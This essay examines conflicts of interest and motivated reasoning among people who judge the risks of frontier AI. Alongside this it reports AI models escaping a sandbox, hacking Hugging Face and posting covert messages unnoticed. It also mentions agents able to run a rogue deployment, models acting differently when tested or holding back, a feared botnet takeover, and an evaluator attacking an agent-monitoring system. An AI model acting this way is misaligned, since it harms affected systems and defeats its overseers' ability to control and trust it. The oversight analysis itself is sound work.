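# Conflicts of Interest and Personal Bias in Judging the Risks of Powerful AI Systems, and How to Detect Them

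## Who judges the risks of powerful AI systems

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Someone has to judge how much harm each new model could do, for example by helping a criminal break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, or by acting against the wishes of the people running it. An *overseer* is a person whose judgement helps decide whether a company may build, use or release such a system.

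Many overseers have a stake in what they conclude about an AI system's risks. Some own shares in the developer or work for it. Others need its permission to study its models, or have argued publicly for years that the danger is great or that it is small. These stakes can bias an honest judgement, and so can a person's habits of mind. Knowing who the overseers are and what kind of question they answer makes the bias easier to detect.

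### Five kinds of overseer

Company safety staff see the most, because they test a model while their colleagues are still building it. One example is Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. In November 2026 METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its safety policy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Some companies also name one officer who is responsible for the safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

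Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, and give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company, called the incident the most significant test yet of the safety oversight that OpenAI's nonprofit arm had kept.

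Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its systems or review its safety claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied the AI agents at work inside the four companies. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge.

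Government bodies can sometimes stop a product outright. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) describes two cases from one summer. OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners because the Trump administration had pressed for a staggered release. It opened them to everyone in July, after what it called a green light from the US government. The Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to temporarily switch both off. The ban ended in late June, after weeks of talks in which Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards.

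Several countries also run public AI safety institutes, which have tested models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces who did what in three of these joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed test tasks on fraud and impersonation, but the published record does not show it running a model, so its officials worked from results others had produced.

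Expert panels have the least direct power because they only give advice, and officials and companies decide what to do with it. The best-known example is the panel of more than a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that published the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026.

### Evaluators move inside the companies

Until 2026, third-party evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model from outside, through the kind of connection a customer's software would use. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer, with access like an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. METR tried this first, in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues recount that one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and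 Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed his company in September to hosting embedded evaluators permanently, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner within days. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

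People disagree about how closely this access resembles an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to staff matters for judgement as well as fairness, because colleagues often point out what an evaluator has missed.

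These arrangements also depend on the developer's consent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, but only from 2028.

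### What a risk judgement is

A *risk judgement* is an overseer's conclusion about how likely or how bad a harm is, or about whether a system has crossed a safety threshold. This is usually a *capability threshold*, a level of ability, set in advance in a company's safety policy, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires additional safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

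The overseer faces several connected questions. Suppose a new model does well on tests of biological knowledge. Someone must decide whether it passes the threshold of giving real help to a person trying to make a weapon. If it does, the developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, and someone must decide whether a determined user could get around the refusals. Finally, someone must decide whether to release the model, postpone it or limit it to selected customers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests that leads up to that decision.

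Deciding whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement, because a test result such as "answered 80% of the questions" doesn't directly show whether the system could help a novice build a weapon. Writing the threshold down beforehand gives the overseer less freedom to decide afterwards that the result was fine. But the company can still rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

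### Why the evidence leaves room for distortion

Overseers rarely have all the evidence they want. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted for their own work, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. The METR and Redwood team at OpenAI could not question the model involved in the Hugging Face incident, and it had so much to read that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Readers of the results have even less evidence. McCandlish said of METR's November report that Anthropic had "redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to go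 faster.

More time would not settle everything, because test results do not carry over reliably to the world outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings in which evaluators try a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that the problem grows when evaluators test many agents working together rather than a single model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, since the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, as it is one of the organisations that OpenAI has since taken on as an embedded assessor, but the point about timing stands on its own. Models have also become better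 at noticing when someone is testing them, and Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

A model may score low on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, because the evaluator ran out of time before finding the right way to draw the ability out, or because the model held back. The overseer has to weigh these explanations, and careful people can weigh them differently. The tests are still useful. Mallen himself thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has.

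The gravest risk judgements concern events that have never happened. In his September essay, Amodei grants that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and that the economic damage was minimal. He reasons that a group of agents just as badly behaved but more capable could do far worse, and worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The reasoning may be sound, but there is no record of earlier takeovers from which to estimate how often they occur, so the conclusion depends on how steeply one thinks the danger rises with capability. Another overseer could conclude from the same incident that a company had a bad fault in its test environment and has now fixed it.

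Even when something does happen, the news can arrive late. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, but Not For Private Gain dates the start of the trouble to two months earlier, when models in training found an unauthorised way onto the internet. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI to explain how it had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks. Anyone who judged the company's monitoring adequate in May would have kept thinking so for some time.

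A weather forecaster, by comparison, can check predictions against results. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, everyone knows by tomorrow night whether it rained. One day proves little, but after a few hundred forecasts the forecaster can count how many of the days marked 70% were wet. If only half were, the forecaster has been overstating the chance of rain and can correct for it.

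Suppose one overseer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely on the first estimate (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90) and about 60% likely on the second, so that record would favour the lower estimate by odds of only three to two. Reaching odds of twenty to one would take about 73 years without a catastrophe, and that assumes the risk stays constant even though the models change every few months.

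Acting on a risk judgement can also make it impossible to test. If an overseer raises the alarm, the company adds safeguards and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one. Amodei's six to twelve months end in 2027. If there is no botnet that year, he may have been wrong, or the industry may have listened to him.

Some questions do get quick answers. When METR's evaluator claimed to have found a way past Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic's engineers could repeat the attack to check. Judges can readily find out whether they were right about a particular safeguard on a particular day, but this gets harder with the broader claims that people care most about.

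### Bias and noise

Judgements can go wrong through *bias*, which is error that leans in one direction, or through *noise*, which is unwanted scatter among judgements that ought to agree. Suppose a company's model has a filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons, and determined attackers would get past it 20% of the time. If three evaluators estimate the figure at 8%, 10% and 12%, their estimates agree closely but are biased, because all of them are too low. If three others estimate it at 5%, 20% and 35%, their estimates are noisy. Their average is exactly right, but the company's decision would depend on which evaluator it asked.

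Anyone can see the noise in the second group without knowing the true figure, because its answers disagree with each other. The bias in the first group stays hidden until someone learns the true figure, which may never happen if the feared event is rare. Until then, the first group will look more trustworthy.

An overseer can err towards reassurance or towards alarm. Estimates of 30%, 33% and 35% for the same filter would be just as biased as the low ones. Too much reassurance can put a dangerous system into the hands of millions of people, while too much alarm can keep a useful one from them and make the next warning easier to ignore. Interests can also push judgments either way. A company that is about to sell shares benefits from reassurance. Amodei reports that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning that it talks up danger to attract attention or to bring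 about rules that favor it over its rivals. Critics could suspect him of soothing investors or of frightening legislators, and nothing that has happened so far would show which suspicion, if either, was right.

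## What counts as a conflict of interest

Amodei has a conflict of interest whichever suspicion is right. He runs a company whose value can change with what he says about the dangers of its products, and that is enough under the most widely used definition. The definition comes from medicine, where the people who judge a drug have often taken money from its maker.

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances creating a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or action on a primary one. The chapter is part of a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, which adopted the definition with small changes from one that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993.

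### The parts of the definition

The primary interest is the purpose of a professional's work. For a doctor it is the patient's health, for a researcher it is sound research, and for an overseer of AI it is a correct judgement of how dangerous a system is, made on behalf of the people the system could hurt.

Secondary interests are the other things the professional stands to gain. The Institute includes money, promotion, recognition and the chance to do favours for friends or students. Most of these are respectable, and a safety tester can reasonably expect to be paid. They become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and compare. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, says he does not think money is more corrupting than the other interests.

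Influence is undue when a secondary interest gets more weight than it should and distorts the decision. There is no numerical threshold for this, and even small gifts may sway people without their noticing.

Rodwin (2018), in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, prefers an older legal definition: someone has a conflict when they have a duty to serve a party or perform a role, and also have incentives or competing loyalties that encourage them to breach it. He thinks Thompson's wording reduces a duty to one of two competing interests, and that the word "undue" invites endless argument about how much influence is too much. Both definitions cover a safety tester who owns shares in the developer, but people applying Rodwin's must also ask what the tester's role is. If the company hired her to find dangers, the shares give her a reason to neglect that duty. If it hired her to help get products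 out on time, the conflict is harder to state, and outsiders should not treat her conclusion as an overseer's anyway.

### What a conflict does not show

A conflict of interest is a feature of the situation, and it exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. Thompson says that claiming that one exists "expresses a tendency", learned from what has happened to other people in similar positions. For example, a football league can bar a referee from her son's match without accusing her of cheating.

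When people protest that they would never let money affect them and point to their record, as they often do, the Institute answers that outsiders usually can't discover anyone's motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Others ask to be judged by their decisions alone, but most people who depend on an expert's decision can't assess it, and those who can may not manage to until the damage is done. This second reply is even stronger for AI than for medicine, because the gravest risk judgements may never be decisively tested.

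Conflicts also vary in severity. Thompson and the Institute judge how likely a secondary interest is to influence someone by its value, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's freedom to decide. They judge the possible harm by the value of the primary interest, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. By nearly all of these criteria, an executive with a large shareholding who decides alone whether a model has crossed a capability threshold has a more serious conflict than a junior engineer with a few shares who runs a fixed test and passes on the score.

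A conflict of interest is therefore different from both bias and corruption. The engineer might lean towards alarm by temperament while the executive judges perfectly. When a gift or the prospect of stock options has distorted a decision, Thompson calls it "the victory of the wrong interest", which may amount to negligence, misconduct or bribery. Establishing that takes evidence of what happened, while a list of shareholdings can be enough to establish a conflict.

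If two overseers disagree about the chance of a catastrophe and one of them owns shares in the developer, that conflict of interest is a reason to check the shareholder's estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

Two duties can conflict even when no private interest is involved. The Institute calls this a conflict of obligation and gives the example of a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential but could protect someone by disclosing it. An embedded evaluator faces the same kind of problem after promising a developer confidentiality and then finding a danger the public ought to know about.

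### Is an apparent conflict a conflict?

Many codes of conduct tell people to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. Thompson and the Institute object that every conflict of interest is partly a matter of appearance, because outsiders can't see motives. If "apparent" conflicts are treated as a separate class, people will conclude that a "real" one requires proof of bad motives. Loose talk of appearances also lets badly informed critics accuse people who have done nothing improper.

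The Government of Canada's *Apparent Conflict of Interest* defines a real conflict as one in which an official knows of a private economic interest strong enough to influence how they do their job. An apparent conflict exists when reasonably well-informed people could properly suspect a real one. Public servants can lose their jobs over an apparent conflict. One disciplined employee argued in court that only a real conflict justifies dismissal, as in private business. The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that the public would not see the civil service as impartial if it tolerated apparent conflicts.

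Part of this disagreement is about terminology. In one Canadian case, a director in a department that gave grants to companies bought shares in a recipient before the public knew of the grant. He said he had acted honestly and with his superior's permission, but a labour board upheld his dismissal. Canada's guidance uses the case to explain "apparent" conflicts of interest. Thompson would simply call it a conflict of interest, because the director had a stake in a company his own department was funding.

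The two views diverge when a reasonable suspicion turns out to be mistaken. The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, calls a conflict merely apparent if the person can show, on request, that the interest doesn't exist or gives no reason to expect an effect on judgement. An evaluator suspected of owning shares in a developer has only an apparent conflict if she can prove that she sold them last year. If she still owns them, more information won't resolve the conflict, and she must give them up, withdraw, or get the informed consent of the people for whom she is judging.

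### The stakes in AI oversight

Overseers of AI have at least seven kinds of stake. These differ in the direction they usually bias a judgement and in how easily a person can give them up.

| Stake | Example | Usual push | Can the overseer shed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | A safety tester owns shares in the developer | Reassurance | Yes, by selling or refusing the shares |
| Salary | A tester needs to stay on good terms with managers | Reassurance | Only by leaving |
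| A hoped-for job | An official would like to work for a developer later | Reassurance | Yes, by ruling the job out |
| Family ties | An adviser's spouse helps run a developer | Towards the spouse's company | Rarely, though someone else can take the decision |
| Future access | An evaluator needs permission to test the next model | Reassurance | Not alone, because the developer controls access |
| Reputation | An expert has publicly predicted disaster, or ridiculed the idea | Towards the earlier prediction | No |
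| Political or moral commitment | A panellist wants AI development to stop, or opposes regulation on principle | Towards the cause | No |

Shareholders in an AI company usually gain from playing down its risks, but they might gain from alarm if it led to rules that hurt a rival more than their own company. One person can also have several stakes at once. A safety employee might have shares, a salary and a decade of public warnings, and there is no reason to expect the resulting biases to cancel out.

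### Should safety staff own shares in the company they assess?

Equity makes up a large part of the pay at frontier AI companies. In one public exchange, a critic asked a new Anthropic employee, whose work would include assessing the character of the company's model Claude, why they were willing to accept equity. The critic thought that, as a basic precaution, someone who might find further training unsafe should not lose a fortune by saying so.

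The employee agreed that the conflict was real and described two ways it could do harm. Owning shares might distort an employee's beliefs about whether a model is safe. Even if those beliefs stayed accurate, the shares might give the employee a reason to act in shareholders' interests. The Institute's definition covers both because it includes actions as well as judgement. The employee weighed these risks against the good that donated shares could do, along with personal freedom, security and family, and decided to accept the equity for now and keep the question open.

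The discussion of pay is more useful than the personal decision. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay comparable with their colleagues'. If it did neither, safety staff could give up their equity and accept much lower pay. The new employee worried that this would drive away able researchers who care about both safety and money and could earn more by making models more capable. This is a good objection to asking individuals to renounce their shares, but a poor one to an equal swap for cash, because staff would give up little apart from the chance of a large gain, which is what creates the conflict. As the new employee pointed out, cash would not remove every stake, because someone who wants to keep a salary may also avoid making trouble.

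Another Anthropic employee thought the worry about equity was overrated. This employee had pledged half of their equity to charity and could not remember thinking about its value while arguing inside the company for commercially costly measures. The employee argued that friends and colleagues distort a person's views far more than equity does, and that the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco matters perhaps ten times as much as equity. Colleagues also planned to donate much larger sums to similar causes, so an employee who gave up their own shares would want the company to prosper almost as much as before.

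Critics replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. That is a fair answer to the claim about memory, and the next section describes relevant experiments. The point about colleagues' donations is harder to dismiss, because it implies that selling the shares would remove only a small part of the stake. But a large social bias doesn't justify leaving a financial one in place, and another participant saw it as a reason to plan for both.

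They also disagreed about who sounds more credible. Inside a company, someone who argues for a delay that would lower the value of their own shares may persuade colleagues who would lose money too. Outsiders have trouble telling what serves the company, and many already assume that warnings of extinction are marketing, so they find an overseer with no shares easier to believe. The case for giving up equity is strongest for people who decide whether to release a model or who publicly vouch for its safety. That includes senior executives, who would be left out of a rule that covered only safety testers even though, as the new employee noted, they have the most shares and the most influence.

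### When the shares belong to a spouse

Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, who had also worked at OpenAI. While he was at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and considering work on AI safety standards, he disclosed that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity and had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He said that he regularly mentioned the conflict at the start of meetings, and that it might rule out a formal role.

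Rodwin explains that American law usually treats a close relative's financial interest as a person's own, because the family shares the benefit. An official may also have a divided loyalty to a spouse even if no money is involved. Karnofsky made a similar point when asked whether his wife, Anthropic's president, would sell her shares in the company. He said he could not claim to be impartial while married to her, with or without equity. He also said the shares carried voting rights, so selling them could affect how Anthropic was governed.

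He added that he had publicly favoured a worldwide pause in AI development, and that almost everything he argued for would tend to lower the value of the shares. This is a reason to give his arguments more credit, since people seldom argue for policies that would lose them money. But it doesn't remove the conflict, because he was judging which policies would cost Anthropic money from the same conflicted position. He concluded that people would have to weigh the conflict for themselves while considering his arguments on their merits.

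### One expert in several roles

An expert's roles can also create a conflict of interest together that no single appointment would create. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes the British roles of Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report. In April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, and cited his position as the report's chair. That July he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds AI safety research. The programme later awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to LawZero, a nonprofit he also founded, for a project he leads.

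Each arrangement had a sensible reason. The report needed staff who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. According to Kahl, a minister told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no part in choosing which projects receive grants. This matters a good deal under the Institute's criteria, because it means Bengio has no discretion over the grant decision that would benefit LawZero.

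Some uncertainty remains, because an adviser can help shape a programme's priorities before anyone applies. The programme published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, and Kahl found no evidence of whether the advisers had been consulted beforehand. Peers had also asked what interests the members declared and whether anyone withdrew from decisions, but the published answer did not address this. Members may well have declared everything, and Kahl directs his questions at the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. A procurement office checks a contract and a grant panel checks applications, but nobody may be responsible for considering how the roles affect each other.

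### An evaluator who depends on alarm

The staff of a nonprofit evaluator that depends on donations from people who fear an AI catastrophe have a financial stake in finding danger, just as an evaluator paid by a developer has a stake in finding none. If the nonprofit reported year after year that the danger was small, some donors would probably give their money to something else.

Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators from receiving pay that depends on a favourable result, or extra pay for discovering more failures. A donor's influence is less direct, because no contract makes the next grant depend on the last finding. It still differs from ordinary professional ambition. A researcher who wants to publish can do so whatever the study concludes, as Rodwin points out, but this nonprofit might not survive if it kept reaching reassuring conclusions.

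Such an evaluator may also need a developer's permission to test its models, which creates an opposing pressure to play down risks. The two pressures may not cancel out, because the donors' fears might determine which dangers the staff look for, while the need for access softens the wording of what they find.

### Is a conviction a conflict?

Take away the donations, and leave only an evaluator who sincerely believes that AI threatens humanity, or one who sincerely believes that such fears are foolish. Some medical writers hold that a strong belief of this kind is itself a conflict of interest. Applied to AI, their argument goes like this:

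1. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a judgement meant to serve a primary one.
2. Secondary interests include things other than money, such as recognition and loyalty to friends.
3. People with a strong political or moral commitment want their cause to win and their view to prove right, which is a different thing from wanting the correct answer.
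4. That wish can distort how they weigh evidence, as money can.
5. So an overseer with a strong commitment about AI has a conflict of interest.

Rodwin collects several versions of this argument, though he rejects its conclusion. The psychiatrist Mario Maj applied the argument to doctors so opposed to medication that they may deny it to severely ill patients. David Horrobin described senior academics who would never put their names to a report of any benefit from smoking. Such people exist, and premises 2 and 4 are hard to deny.

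Premise 3 is the weak point. An overseer who has studied the evidence and concluded that AI is dangerous has done what the job requires. Treating that conclusion as a secondary interest would leave the work to people who had reached no conclusion. The premise becomes plausible when the overseer would lose something by changing their mind, such as a following, friends or a reputation for foresight.

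Rodwin's main objection to counting strong opinions as conflicts of interest is that every expert would have one. Most scholars have a point of view, and a label that applies to everyone doesn't identify the cases that need attention. Some writers also use the broader definition to excuse financial conflicts, arguing that if medicine tolerates strong opinions, it should tolerate industry money too. Supporters could reply that conflicts vary in severity, so some would matter more than others even if everyone had one. This answers the objection in principle, but someone would still have to rank people by the strength of their beliefs.

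Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, try to distinguish conflicts of interest from other interests using rules of thumb. A person can in principle get rid of a conflict of interest, but not a discipline or a set of beliefs. A conflict pushes consistently in one direction, whereas they think the direction of personal interests is unpredictable. And a conflict such as company sponsorship can distort a whole field, while one person's beliefs affect only that person's work.

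In AI, a predictable direction is a poor test for telling a conflict of interest from a personal belief, because an overseer who has spent ten years publicly warning about AI, or mocking such warnings, will also lean predictably. Beliefs may also spread across a field if its members come from the same circles. Whether the stake can be removed is a better test, and it matters in practice because the only way to remove a belief from a decision is to remove the person who holds it.

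Removing people for their beliefs can itself introduce bias. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration excluded from advisory committees over "intellectual" conflicts. Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had excluded nobody for supporting a drug. An AI panel could become biased in the same way if it dropped members who had warned of catastrophe and kept those who had dismissed it, or the reverse.

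Some supposed conflicts of belief are ordinary conflicts of interest. Rodwin gives the example of radiologists who publish studies favouring routine breast screening. Critics attribute this to their intellectual outlook, but radiologists also earn money from screening. Similarly, an overseer who is paid a salary by a campaign to pause AI has a financial conflict, and one who reviews a safety test they designed is judging their own work.

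The remaining case is sincere belief with no money or office attached. Kalkar and colleagues write that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are "harder to identify and contain", and they call for research on how to do so. Medical journals have not settled how to handle these interests. *Requirements of health policy and services journals for authors* (2017) found that 54 of 67 journals asked authors to disclose some kind of non-financial interest, but only eight named political interests and only seven named ideological ones. *Confirmation bias and quantitative approach in psychiatry* (2024) proposes that researchers declare their ideological interests, but says this could stigmatise some views and discourage people from studying controversial subjects. It suggests limiting the declaration to opinions on the subject of the study.

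The same limit would suit AI oversight. A panellist could state how likely they thought a catastrophe was before they saw the evidence, without describing their politics. Readers could then see how much the evidence had changed that estimate, and nobody would have to decide whether the panellist's initial belief was a conflict of interest.

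## How personal stakes distort honest judgement

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. It is the main reason to worry about honest overseers. If a panellist's estimate changes after he sees the evidence, comparing the two estimates doesn't show whether he weighed the evidence fairly or wanted a particular answer and found respectable reasons for it.

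### How a wish becomes a conclusion

Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) reviews several decades of psychological experiments and proposes an account of how personal stakes distort judgement. She argues that people can't simply believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The distortion enters while they gather material for that case, and they miss it because they don't realise how much they have left out.

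Suppose an overseer must judge whether a developer's new model would give a novice real help in making a weapon. Because she owns shares in the developer, she hopes it would not.

Her hope may begin by changing her question from how much the model helps to whether it is true that the model doesn't help much. This matters because people testing an idea tend to look for instances that fit it. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, participants read about a person and, days later, judged whether that person would suit a certain job. Those considering a job for an extravert recalled more extraverted behaviour, and those considering a job for an introvert recalled more introverted behaviour, though neither group had anything to gain from the answer. Kunda thinks a wish may only lead people to ask a leading question, which their ordinary habits of thought then answer in a biased way, though it may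 also make them search for longer.

Then the overseer searches her memory. Kunda and two colleagues led some participants to think that introversion was desirable and others to think the same of extraversion. The first group was quicker to recall times when they had been introverted. The overseer may similarly find it easier to remember earlier models that scored well on biology tests and did no harm than a test that missed something.

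The overseer also chooses which rules of reasoning to apply. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run was green, and participants learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cabs are. Most people ignore how common they are. When researchers asked participants to answer as the green company's lawyer would, they took it into account, which helped their client when green cabs were rare. The rule is sound, but people used it when it was useful to them, though Kunda adds that they may just have been thinking harder. If six out of ten novices did well with the model's help, the overseer might remember that ten people is a very small sample. If only one had done well, she might not have thought about the sample size.

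Finally, an assessor decides how much proof is enough, and personal stakes can shift that threshold. Kunda and a colleague gave participants a detailed study reporting that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Heavy coffee drinkers were harder to persuade that caffeine was harmful, and people who consumed little caffeine were harder to persuade that it was protective. Both groups rated the study's methods as less sound when the finding was unwelcome.

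An overseer who has warned about AI for ten years can go through the same steps in the opposite direction. He starts by asking whether the model is as dangerous as he feared. He easily recalls tests that missed something, and when only one novice did well, he notices that the sample was small.

Personal stakes distort judgement only within limits. The caffeine readers who disliked a study's conclusion could still tell its stronger methods from its weaker ones. In another experiment, participants watched someone get a perfect score in a history quiz, expecting him to be either their partner or their opponent in a later game. The future opponents rated his knowledge lower and put more of his score down to luck, but even they rated him above average. When people have very little information, they may be unable to justify the conclusion they want. Men who expected to go on a date with a woman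 usually rated her as more likeable than other men did, but not when all they knew about her was her taste in food, colours and the like.

Kunda's account therefore predicts that a stake will distort some risk judgements much more than others. The distortion should be small when engineers can simply repeat a test. It should be much larger when someone has to judge whether mixed results amount to "real help" for a novice, because there is plenty of evidence and no agreed way to combine it.

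### Lying, wishing and different starting points

Three overseers could each report a 5% chance that a model would help a novice build a weapon, for different reasons. The first believes the figure is 20% but reports 5% to protect the company. The second believes 5%, but would have estimated 20% if she had owned no shares. The third believes 5% because he studied earlier models and concluded that such help rarely makes much difference, and he would say the same whoever paid him.

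| Why the overseer says 5% | Private belief | Would a reward for accuracy change the answer? | Would a different stake change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Motivated reasoning | 5% | Little or not at all | Yes |
| A different starting belief | 5% | No | No |

Economists call a liar's distortion strategic because he chooses it to get something, whereas a motivated reasoner believes her own distorted figure. Fines and professional discipline can deter the liar, but not the motivated reasoner, because she doesn't think she is distorting anything.

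The table also suggests how to tell the three apart. Researchers can test for lying by paying people for accuracy in private and seeing whether the distortion goes away. They can also assign stakes at random, so that people on the two sides start with the same beliefs on average. Two groups of experiments have done both.

### The same lawsuit, read from two sides

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had too. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), before bargaining each player wrote down what a neutral person would think was a fair settlement and guessed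 the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the real award earned a $1 bonus.

The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in cash. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's decision set the payment at $30,560.

Earlier rounds of this research had shown that pairs with very different expectations of the judge's decision were less likely to settle. But that could have been because stubborn people both make extreme guesses and refuse deals. So the 1995 experiment varied when people learned their roles. Half the pairs learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and the other half learned only after reading it and making their guesses. By the time they bargained, everyone had a side and the same money at stake, so the two groups differed only in whether they had read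 the evidence as partisans.

Pairs who learned their roles before reading the material settled less often. Because the researchers controlled who learned what and when, they could conclude that reading as a partisan caused the disagreement. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, which fits Kunda's account well. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had already found that negotiators remembered more of the information that favoured their own side.

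Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that in their lawsuit experiments, plaintiffs' guesses about the award were on average almost twice as large as defendants'. They repeated the experiment with business students, whose payoffs counted towards their grades. Among 26 pairs who learned their roles before reading the case, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 35% of these pairs failed to settle. Another 23 pairs did an exercise designed to reduce the bias. Across all 49 pairs, the average gap was $6,562 among those who settled and $41,800 among those who did not.

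Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles before reading. The effect was much smaller, though, and the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect over that of an effect. They still count the replication as successful, partly because players' tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole link between knowing one's role and failing to settle. The direction of the 1995 result looks believable, but its size is not reliable.

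### Paid to be impartial

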